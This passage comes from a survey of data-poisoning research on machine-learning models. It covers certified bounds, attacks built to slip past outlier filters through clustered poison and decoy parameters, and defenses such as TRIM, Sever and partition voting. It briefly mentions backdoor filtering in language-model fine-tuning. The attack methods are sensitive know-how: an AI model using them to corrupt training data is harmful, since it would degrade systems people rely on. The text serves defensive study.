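where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for an example that is safely on the correct side, at least 1 for a misclassified one, and grows without limit as the example moves deeper into the wrong side. Because every mistake costs at least 1, the average hinge loss is an upper limit on the error rate.

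The worst-case loss on new data is hard to calculate directly, so Steinhardt and colleagues replaced it in three steps with something they could calculate:

1. They took the average loss on the clean training data in place of the loss on new data.
2. They added the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so this can only make the total larger.
3. They supposed that the defender trains on all of the clean data, including the part that the filter would remove.

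Let $L$ be the total loss over a dataset, $n$ the number of clean examples and α the poisoning rate. The result is what they call the minimax loss,

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\, L(w;\, D_{tr} \cup D_p),$$

where $D_p$ contains αn poisoned examples. The attacker picks the poison first, and the learner then picks the best model for the combined data. The attacker and the learner now care about the same quantity, one trying to increase it and the other to reduce it, which makes the problem much easier than the original nested optimization.

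If the order is reversed so that the attacker moves second, the attacker can only do better. Against a model that is already fixed, the best attack is simply αn copies of the one accepted example with the highest loss. Therefore

$$M \le \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \frac{1}{n} L(w; D_{tr}) + \alpha \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y).$$

Any choice of $w$ gives a valid upper bound. In the one-dimensional example with $w = 2$, the average loss on clean points is about 0.083. The highest-loss point that the filter accepts is a positive one at −2, with a loss of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the bound is 0.083 + 0.015 × 5 ≈ 0.16, so no attack that passes the filter can push the error above roughly 16%. If the filter accepted points as far out as 50 on the wrong side, the best bound would be about 0.88, which is too loose to be useful. The 16% bound is also far above the 2.3% error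 that the midpoint classifier reached, partly because the hinge loss also penalizes correctly classified points close to the boundary.

With thousands of features, the defender needs a systematic way of finding a good $w$. The algorithm alternates between the attacker's move and the learner's:

1. Start with all parameters at zero.
2. Find the accepted example with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to a list.
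3. Calculate $U$ for the current model, and keep the lowest value found so far.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the combined loss on the clean data and the new example.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list has αn examples.

The lowest $U$ is the upper bound on $M$, and the list is a working attack. Training on the clean data plus the list gives a lower bound, so the defender can measure the gap between the bounds. For a convex loss, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that this gap is at most the learner's average regret, which is how much worse the learner did per round than the best single model chosen in hindsight. With suitable step sizes, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. On MNIST-1-7, a 30% attack takes about 3,900 rounds.

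The certificate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data (step 1 of the approximation), which holds if the dataset is large enough and the learner keeps the parameters small. The second is that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter to the model (step 3), which is less certain with strict thresholds. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated their filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, and a defender who did the same would discard at least 30% of the genuine examples.

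A defender also can't calculate this certificate for a dataset that may already be poisoned, because the calculation requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues describe it as a tool for comparing defenses at the design stage, for example on well-known public datasets, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Digits, dogs and film reviews

The experiments combined the distance and slab filters. At first, the defender was given the true center of each class, which no real defender knows. An attack that succeeds against this ideal filter would probably succeed against a practical version too.

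The defense worked well on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish contains 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. At a 30% poisoning rate, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, so if the assumptions hold, no undiscovered attack could do much more harm.

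Results were much worse on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that a model classifies as favorable or unfavorable. A poisoning rate of only 3% raised the model's error from 12% to 23%. Each review is represented by its counts of 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the weakness to these irrelevant features, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes farther apart, much as in the example with 10,000 features.

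For text, the gap between the upper bound and the damage from the best attack found was also wide. The upper bound ignores the fact that word counts must be whole numbers, so it covers attacks that no real document could contain. The exact search for whole-number poison was too slow for IMDB, so the researchers had to round fractional counts at random. With 3% poisoned data, the true worst-case test error is somewhere between 23% and an upper bound too high to be useful.

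The image results changed when the filter had to estimate the class centers from the poisoned data:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Error without poison | Error under attack, true centers | Error under attack, estimated centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The one-dimensional example shows part of the reason if the attacker adds 30 positive points instead of three. When the filter measures distance from the true center at +1, the attacker can place the points no farther out than −2, and the error rises to about 5%. When the filter measures from the estimated center, the poison pulls that center down to about 0.1, so the attacker can place the points at −2.9 and the error rises to about 7%.

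With more features, the attacker can do more harm by rotating the slab filter. The filter measures distance along the line between the two class centers, and enough poison on one side turns that line. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put almost all of its poison in one spot, which rotated the slab until poison far beyond the center of the opposite class could pass. The distance filter alone didn't stop the attack.

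This requires a large amount of poisoned data. At poisoning rates of up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with estimated centers, although the method has weaker theoretical support in that setting. A real attacker is more likely to control 3% of the training data than 30%, so the filters look adequate for these two datasets.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

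Koh and colleagues then looked for attacks that would pass all five filters while adding at most 3% poisoned data. They grouped the filters by how strongly a few added points affect the scores, and used a different method against each group.

The nearest-neighbor, singular-value and training-loss filters react strongly to small groups of points. An attacker can therefore get past them by placing many poisoned points close together:

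- **Nearest neighbors.** Every point in a tight cluster has close neighbors, even if the whole cluster is far from the real data.
- **Singular-value residual.** A cluster adds weight to its own direction, so that direction is more likely to be among the ones the filter treats as normal.
- **Training loss.** The defender calculates this score with a model trained on the poison. Fitting one point in a cluster means fitting all of them, so the model gains more from fitting the cluster than it would from a single outlier.

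The distance and slab filters are less sensitive because 3% poison can hardly move the class centers. The attacker treats these filters as constraints and, after each step that increases the damage, moves any point that has left the feasible set back to the nearest point inside it. Recalculating the centers as the poison changes raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points compared with using the clean centers.

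The two tricks might have conflicted. If the most harmful attack needed points spread all over the feasible set, clustering them would have weakened it. Koh and colleagues proved that it doesn't, under these conditions:

- The defender trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression.
- The defender removes everything outside a fixed feasible set, then minimizes the average training loss, with or without a penalty on large parameters.
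- For each class, the feasible set is convex, meaning that any point on the line between two accepted points is also accepted.

Under these conditions, if a set of poisoned points makes the defender learn particular parameters, the attacker can produce exactly the same parameters using no more points, placed at two locations, one per class. The number of copies at each location may have to be fractional.

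In a support vector machine, a poisoned point with zero loss has no effect on the trained parameters, so the attacker can drop it. The effect of every other point is proportional to its position, so two points with the same label have the same combined effect as two copies of their midpoint. The set of points that pass the filter is convex, so the midpoint passes too. The attacker can therefore replace all the remaining poisoned points in each class with copies of their average.

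In practice the feasible set isn't fixed, because moving the poison also changes the scores. Koh and colleagues argue that clustering the poison usually changes them in the attacker's favor. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

Getting past the training-loss filter took an extra step, because clustering the poisoned points doesn't guarantee that they have a low loss. The attacker first looks for a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well. The paper calls this model's parameters decoy parameters. The attacker then uses only poisoned points that the decoy would fit. If the attack works, the defender's trained model ends up close to the decoy, so the poisoned points have a low loss. The decoy made a large difference, since an improved version of the 2017 attack without it reached only 10%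 error on Enron against the training-loss filter.

The strongest of the paper's three attacks raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, even against whichever of the five filters worked best. In both cases, the poisoning rate was 3% and the defender removed 5% of each class. Another of the attacks needed little computation, reaching 17% error on Enron after 27 seconds on two processor cores.

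The image datasets were again harder to damage. In a test of the slowest attack, 3% poison raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, which agrees with the 2017 certificates. The full MNIST dataset, with all ten digits, was more vulnerable, and a linear model's error on it rose from 7.5% to at least 13.7%.

The five filters contributed very unequally. The distance filter was essential, since without a limit on distance the attacker could change the model at will. The slab filter lowered the error under attack by a few percentage points on every dataset. This mattered most for the images, where the error on MNIST-1-7 at 1% poison would have reached 4% without the filter. The training-loss filter lowered the error by a few points on Enron. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbor and singular-value filters.

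Koh and colleagues ran the five filters one at a time and don't report a test of them together. They built each attack to pass all five, so combining the filters might not have helped much. Combining them could also remove up to a quarter of the training data, if each filter removed a different 5%.

### How much the attacker was given

The attacks in these tests were white-box, and the attacker also knew the test set the defender would use to measure the error. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker this knowledge because a defense should hold even against an attacker who has it. Steinhardt and colleagues add that relying on secrecy is widely considered poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct how a system works.

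This result is good evidence that the filters offer no reliable protection, but weaker evidence that an attack would cause 24% error in practice, because the attacker used the test set. The attacker built each decoy by adding test examples with flipped labels to the training data, then kept the decoy that did the most damage on the test set. The researchers measured the final error on the same examples. Enron has only 1,035 test emails, so some of the damage may be specific to them, and the error on new mail could be lower.

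An attacker can probably do serious harm without the test set. The 2017 attack raised the error on IMDB to 23% using only the clean training data, even against a filter that used the true class centers. That attack faced only the distance and slab filters, so the result may not carry over exactly to other defenses.

Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about the defender's model. The defender used a different loss function, stopped after a single pass through the data, or penalized large parameters more or less than the attacker expected. Stronger penalties generally increased the damage. The attacks mostly remained effective, and the strongest one was the least affected. But the training-loss filter blocked much of the damage when the attacker had the wrong loss function or training method, because the attacker could no longer predict which examples the defender's model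 would fit badly. A defender who keeps those details private therefore gets some benefit from this filter, at least until an attacker allows a larger safety margin.

In all of these tests the attacker knew the clean training data, so the paper doesn't show how much weaker the attacks would be if the attacker had to use substitute data.

The models were also all linear. The attacks assume that the defender finds the parameters with the lowest possible training loss, which is realistic for a support vector machine but not for a neural network. The 2017 certificates rely on the same assumption, so they don't apply to neural networks either. Koh and colleagues note that poison that works on a neural network trained from one random starting point might fail on one trained from another. However, a single poisoned point might trap training in a very bad solution.

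In other respects, the tests favored the defender. The attacks never tried to make a filter remove useful clean examples, as a clever attacker might. Human reviewers might still catch some of the poison, because a harmful set of word counts may not correspond to a grammatical sentence, but the filters are meant for datasets too large to read.

Koh and colleagues doubted that a better outlier detector would be enough, because even a perfect model of what clean data look like can't always stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages. The attacker can add points that each look plausible but all pull the averages in the same direction.

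Koh and colleagues saw a more basic problem in the loss function. Suppose the learner minimized its number of mistakes on the training data. With 124 poisoned emails among 4,137 clean ones, the best model for the clean data would make at most 124 extra mistakes on the poison. The learner's choice makes no more mistakes in total, so it can make at most 124 more on the clean emails than the best model does. That would raise the error on the clean training data by at most three percentage points, whereas the attack raised test error by 21. The hinge loss gives no such protection, because one distant point can add as much loss as dozens of ordinary mistakes. However, minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and a loss with an upper limit could leave the learner stuck in a bad solution. Koh and colleagues were more hopeful about training methods with proven robustness, such as Sever,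 which was published the same year.

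## 2018–2019: training that tolerates a corrupted fraction of the data

The filters of 2017 and 2018 tried to recognize poisoned examples before training, and attackers got past them with poison that looked acceptable. Two defenses from 2018, TRIM and Sever, let some poison stay in the training data and try to limit its combined effect on the model. The defender only has to catch the examples that together distort the model, since those that barely change it do little harm.

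### How far an attacker can move an average

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) sets out the contamination model behind much of this work. The attacker inspects all n clean samples and can replace up to εn of them with anything, where ε is less than one half. Since ε is a share of the whole dataset, ε = 10% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 11.1% relative to the remaining clean samples. In a weaker version, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the attacker can only add examples and must choose them without seeing the clean ones.

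Training a model involves a lot of averaging, and one corrupted value can greatly change an average. The mean and the median (the middle value) of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 are both 10. If an attacker replaces the 12 with 1,012, the mean jumps to 210 and the median stays at 10. The attacker can move the mean to any number by changing a single value, but the median will stay between 9 and 11 whichever value they change.

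Taking the median of each feature separately protects data less well as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the data are poisoned examples with very high values. The median of one feature then moves by only about 0.14. But a poisoned example can be extreme in every feature at once, so with 10,000 features every median moves by that much, and the estimated center ends up 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 units from the true one. An error that large can easily hide a difference of a few units between two classes.

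According to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same weakness. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the best possible error is proportional to ε and doesn't depend on the number of features. Since the 1970s, statisticians had known of an estimator that achieves this error, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions.

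Diakonikolas and Kane explain the way out. To move the mean by a distance δ, a share ε of the data must lie on average at least δ/ε away in that direction, which adds at least

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in the same direction. If 1% of the data moves the mean by 0.5, those examples lie about 50 units out and add 25 to a variance that should be 1. A standard calculation finds the direction with the largest variance, so the defender can look there and remove the most extreme points. If the same 1% moves the mean by only 0.05, it adds just 0.25 to the variance and may escape notice, but it also does little damage. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the data and computing time this approach needs, and Sever builds on their filter.

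### TRIM: fit, discard the worst-fitting points, fit again

TRIM is simpler and doesn't look for directions at all. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a price, from a weighted sum of features. The difference between the actual number and the prediction is the residual, and training minimizes the mean squared residual. If there are N examples and n of them are clean, TRIM works as follows:

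1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use that model to calculate the residuals of all N examples.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The simplest regression predicts the same number for every input, so fitting it means taking an average. Suppose the clean values are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and the attacker adds two values of 20. If TRIM starts from 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20, the average is 11.6. It then keeps the five values closest to 11.6, which are the clean ones, and their average is the correct value, 10.

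If TRIM instead starts with 10, 11, 12, 20 and 20, their average is 14.6, and the five values closest to 14.6 are the same five. TRIM stops there, with a worse answer than the 12.9 that comes from averaging all seven values. The defender could try several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss, which would identify the right answer here.

TRIM always stops, because neither refitting nor reselecting can raise the loss and there are only so many subsets to choose from. In practice it took a few dozen rounds at most. Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound for the best possible choice of n examples. If α is the poisoning rate and $\hat\theta$ is the model fitted to that choice, then at least (1 − α)n clean examples, forming a set $D'$, satisfy

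$$\mathrm{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, \theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the model trained on clean data and $\mathcal{L}$ is its training loss. The reason is short. The clean examples are themselves a possible choice of n, so the best choice has a total loss no higher than theirs. At most αn of the chosen examples are poisoned, so the rest are clean, and dividing the total loss among them gives the bound. At a poisoning rate of 20%, their error is at most 1.25 times the clean loss.

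The bound assumes nothing about how the clean data are distributed, which is unusual. However, TRIM may stop before it reaches the best choice, as in the unlucky start above. The bound also doesn't cover the clean examples left out of $D'$, where the model's errors could be very large.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three prediction tasks: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, and the attacker controlled 4% to 20% of the training set. The strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error of undefended models by up to 156. In the warfarin test, with the attacker controlling 20% of the training set, it changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. The model in that case was LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights.

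With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's for LASSO and for ridge regression, which uses a different penalty. On the house-price data, LASSO with TRIM even did 6% better than without poison. The attack multiplied ridge regression's error on that data by 60, and the older defenses did much worse than TRIM. Huber regression, which gives large residuals less weight, had three times the error of the undefended poisoned model, and RONI, the retraining test from the spam experiments, had 18% more error than that model. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and rejects those that leave too many outliers, still had 4.7 times the clean model's error. TRIM was also the fastest, at 0.02 seconds.

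These experiments favored the defender because the attackers had optimized their poison against ordinary regression, not TRIM, and because TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender doesn't know.

### When the amount of poison is unknown

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured how much that number matters by poisoning the same three datasets at a rate of 4% and running TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error rose both when the guess was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean examples. Without a clean reference set, the defender can't tell from a validation score which guess is right.

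iTrim, a version of TRIM, runs TRIM with a series of guesses at the poisoned fraction and records the training loss for each. Raising the guess reduces the loss sharply until the poison is gone, after which it only removes ordinary examples and the loss hardly changes. iTrim picks the first guess at which the loss curve flattens.

Müller and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew nothing about the model and had only substitute data. The attacker took real examples whose answers were near one end of the allowed range and moved those answers to the other end. Across 26 datasets, a 4% poisoning rate doubled the error of most of the seven model types. iTrim did consistently better than TRIM with a fixed guess of a 14% poisoning rate, especially when the true rate was much lower.

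The warfarin results give a sense of scale. Fifty-nine contributors supplied the data, about 1.7% each, so a single dishonest contributor could plausibly supply the 2% used in this test:

| Model | Average dose error, clean data | With 2% poison | With 2% poison and iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Small neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
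| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

Without iTrim, the number of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20% of the right one dropped by a median of 21% across the models; with it, the median drop was zero.

Huber regression worked here without an added defense, though it had made things worse in the 2018 house-price test. Changing the answers leaves large residuals, which Huber regression is designed to discount, while the 2018 attack produced poison that resembled the real data. iTrim probably benefits from the large residuals too. Its loss curve bends sharply because the poisoned examples fit so badly, and an attacker who knew about iTrim could try to smooth the bend with poison that has a range of residuals. Müller and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

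### Sever: find the direction in which the poison pulls

A harmful training example can have a small residual, because an example with extreme features can pull the fitted model close to itself. The decoy attack on the training-loss filter exploited a similar effect. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) used gradients instead of residuals.

The gradient of an example's loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that describes how the loss would change if that parameter changed. For linear regression with squared loss it is

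$$\nabla f_i(w) = x_i\,(w \cdot x_i - y_i),$$

the residual multiplied by the features, so an example with extreme features can have a large gradient despite a modest residual. Training keeps adjusting the parameters until the gradients average out to about zero. If poison holds the model in a bad place, the clean examples pull it back toward a better one and the poison has to balance that pull. There are far fewer poisoned examples than clean ones, so each must pull much harder, and they must mostly pull the same way.

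Sever repeats these steps:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way on the remaining examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score equal to the square of its extent along that direction.
5. If the total score is low enough, stop. Otherwise, remove high-scoring examples and start again.

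Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on 100 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones. After training, the clean gradients might lie at (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), with 25 examples at each. Their average is (0.5, 0), so the five poisoned gradients must average (−10, 0) to cancel them. If all five lie exactly there, the variance is about 6 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Sever therefore scores examples along the first axis, where each poisoned example gets 100 and each clean one gets 2.25 or 0.25.

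In the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyzed, Sever draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and removes every example that scores at or above it, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Here Sever removes all five poisoned examples and, on average, just over one clean example. The remaining gradients no longer cancel, so retraining moves the parameters back toward their correct values.

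If the five poisoned gradients had the same length but pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out. Sever might then miss them, but they couldn't keep the model at bad parameter values.

With only two parameters, the defender could find the poison from the length of its gradients alone. With 10,000 parameters, a clean gradient that varies by 1 in every direction is about 100 long, and an otherwise similar poisoned gradient with an extra 20 in one direction is only about 102 long. But if 1% of the examples share that extra 20, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 5. The defender needs enough examples to distinguish this increase from random variation.

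### Drug and spam data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with training on all the data, RANSAC, and filters based on distance, loss or gradient length.

The drug data came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds. The training set had 3,084 examples, and the task was to predict a compound's effect on a protein using 410 features. The attack pushed ridge regression toward predicting the same value for every compound. Most of the other defenses did worse than no defense because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the poison more influence.

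For the spam test, the researchers took the Enron emails and the attack algorithm of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, and tried 96 settings of the attack:

| Data | Poisoning rate | Without poison | Other methods | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51–2.33 | 1.42 |
| Enron spam (error rate, worst attack) | 1% | 3% | 13.4–20.5% | 7.3% |

At a poisoning rate of 3%, the worst attack still raised Sever's error on Enron to 13.5%, because the damaged model classified some of the poison correctly. A safely classified example has zero hinge loss and therefore zero gradient, so Sever can't detect it. After Sever removed the other poison and retrained, the model began to misclassify the hidden examples, and their scores rose. Two rounds kept the error at or below 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks examined. The other six needed a third round, which kept the error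 at or below 7.4%.

This is a large improvement on the 24% error that Koh and colleagues' strongest attack caused against the older filters at the same poisoning rate. But the researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also tested Sever against the most damaging attacks from a fixed collection, and didn't design new ones to beat it. An attacker who did might be able to hide the poison in more layers. Sever also had an advantage similar to TRIM's, because the researchers used the true amount of poison to set how many examples to remove. In the drug test, the four rounds removed roughly twice as many examples in total as the attacker had added.

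### What the guarantee assumes

Sever's guarantee rests on two conditions, which must hold for every setting of the parameters that training could reach. First, the clean gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Second, their average must be within σ√ε of the average gradient over all possible clean data, which requires a large sample. If both hold, and γ measures how far ordinary training stops short of a zero gradient, then with a probability of at least 90% Sever returns parameters at which the gradient of the true loss is no larger than

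$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}).$$

The O notation omits a constant factor that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a convex loss, a small gradient means the model's loss is close to the lowest possible. The defender has to supply σ and needs some upper limit on ε, since the theory fails if there is too much corruption.

Sever's experiments used far fewer examples than its theory requires. The general result requires a number of examples at least proportional to the number of parameters divided by ε, but the Enron data had 5,116 features and only 4,137 training emails. The theorem for linear regression requires on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where d is the number of features. The drug data had 410 features, so $d^5$ alone is more than ten trillion. Sever still worked on these datasets, so the evidence for its practical value comes from the experiments rather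 than the theorems.

Heavy-tailed clean data, in which rare but genuine values lie far from the rest, limit the accuracy of any defense of this kind. Suppose 1% of a dataset lies ten standard deviations out along one feature, which shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. Those examples could be a real group or points planted by an attacker. The data look the same in both cases, as with the two newsletters in Kearns and Li's proof, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.05 standard deviations in one of them. In general, when the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the unavoidable error is proportional to σ√ε. Diakonikolas and Kane note that existing algorithms reach this limit to within a constant factor.

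Patients who need an unusual dose because of a rare gene variant could look like corruption to either TRIM or Sever. Removing them might even lower the average error, the measure both papers report, so a lower average doesn't show whether a method removed bad measurements or unusual patients. With small amounts of poison, Sever and all the methods compared with it produced a lower error on the drug data than training on the clean data did, apparently because they removed some natural outliers.

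Clean gradients also often vary a great deal in a few directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues list this as a limitation of Sever, which relies on the variance being small in every direction. If the clean data vary more in one direction than the poison does in another, Sever may remove clean examples instead of poisoned ones.

For neural networks, the loss isn't convex, so the theorem guarantees only a point with a small gradient, which can still be a bad model. The 2018 experiments covered only linear models, though later researchers tested Sever against attacks on neural networks.

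Sever is also hard to scale to large models because it needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch. For Enron, these gradients form a table of about 21 million numbers, which is easy to handle. For 50,000 images and a network with 10 million parameters, the table would hold 500 billion numbers. A defender could use only the gradients of the network's last layer, which might miss some poison, or recalculate gradients instead of storing them, which takes longer.

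### Intervening during training

*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) builds protection into training itself, whereas Sever examines the gradients only after training has finished. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates the average gradient over the data and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The paper replaces the average at each step with a robust estimate, which limits how far poison can push any single step. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) supports the approach in theory by showing that bounded variation in the clean gradients is enough for robust learning, though not necessarily with the best possible error.

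Diakonikolas and colleagues considered the same method and gave two reasons for filtering less often. A round of filtering takes longer than a step of gradient descent, and when they filtered repeatedly, most rounds removed nothing. This method, too, needs outside information. The version in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) takes the level of corruption as an input and uses different algorithms for corrupted and heavy-tailed data, so the defender has to decide in advance which problem the data have.

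Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, used gradients to select examples while a neural network trains. For each class, their method picks examples whose gradients are central to the rest and assigns every other example to the nearest of these. It then drops any central example that has no others assigned to it. They found that the harmful examples in several targeted attacks become isolated early in training. When a network trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images in one test were responsible for the attack's success. Dropping the examples with the highest loss removed mostly clean images instead.

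Yang and colleagues' method might do badly against error-generic poison because it looks for isolated gradients, while Sever looks for many gradients that point in a similar direction. Tightly clustered poison, like that of Koh and colleagues, would have nearly identical gradients and would never look isolated. Yang and colleagues tested only targeted attacks and backdoors, so their results don't show how well the method handles error-generic poison.

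*GradSentry* (2026) applies gradient filtering to the fine-tuning of language models, where an owner trains an existing model further on new data. It also deals with backdoors, but it includes a test that is useful for any filter, which measures how much data the filter removes when there is no poison. On four clean datasets it kept 97% of the examples on average, but only 89% on WebQA, a question-answering dataset. An owner who runs such a filter as a precaution could therefore lose about a tenth of a clean dataset.

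*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains models to withstand deliberately wrong labels and evaluates defenses mainly by overall accuracy. It tests each defense on correctly labeled examples twice, once after training on the attacker's labels and once after training on clean ones, which shows how much accuracy the defense loses when there is no attack. The comparison includes the nearest-neighbor label correction of Paudice and colleagues and, for the IMDB film reviews, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model. The attacker in these tests can change only labels and is therefore weaker than the attacker in the Enron experiments.

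## 2020–2026: guarantees from splitting the training data

Sever's guarantee depends on how much the clean gradients vary, which a defender can't measure when the data may be poisoned. In 2020, two research groups independently proved guarantees that assume nothing about the data. Both methods train many models on small portions of the dataset and combine their predictions by vote, so a few poisoned examples can influence only a few models. The 2008 defense that cut network traffic into time slices used a similar vote, but without a proof.

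### One vote per poisoned example

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the data with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. The method, DPA for short, has four steps:

1. Calculate the hash of each training example. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by the number of parts, k, and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
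3. Train one model on each part.
4. Let all k models classify a new input, and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the owner assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one at the front would move all the others to different parts and could change every model. With such a hash, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote on any input. Training on the same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed.

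Suppose 50 models vote on a photo, with 32 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 4 for other classes. One poisoned image can at best turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces the lead of 18 by two. Nine poisoned images can bring the vote to 23–23. If "cat" comes first in the order of classes, it still wins, so the certificate is nine insertions. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is only eight. In general, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the winner $c$ is

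$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. An altered image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A certificate of nine therefore covers only four altered images.

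The certificate holds whatever the poison looks like, so the clusters and decoys that got past the outlier filters give the attacker no extra advantage. The owner can also calculate it after training on data that may already be poisoned, which the 2017 bound for outlier removal didn't allow. If the attacker made no more than $\bar\rho$ changes, the clean data would have produced the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, and the owner needs some reason to believe the attacker stayed within the limit.

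An owner can combine the vote with an older defense such as TRIM, as long as each part is filtered separately. The filter then counts as part of the training algorithm, so the certificate still holds. Filtering the whole dataset at once would break the certificate, because one poisoned example could change which clean examples remain in many parts.

### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small color photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified prediction:

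| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Ordinary networks trained on all the images exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the individual models lose, but on CIFAR-10, tolerating nine poisoned images still lowers accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but it also makes each model less accurate and the votes closer. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowered the typical certificate.

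Most of the loss disappears if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the owner splits up only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half the test images. A version specialized for telling 1s from 7s certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can insert or alter images.

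### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee for bagging, the random sampling that Biggio and colleagues had tried in 2011. Jia and colleagues drew only 30 to 500 images per sample, so most samples contained no poison.

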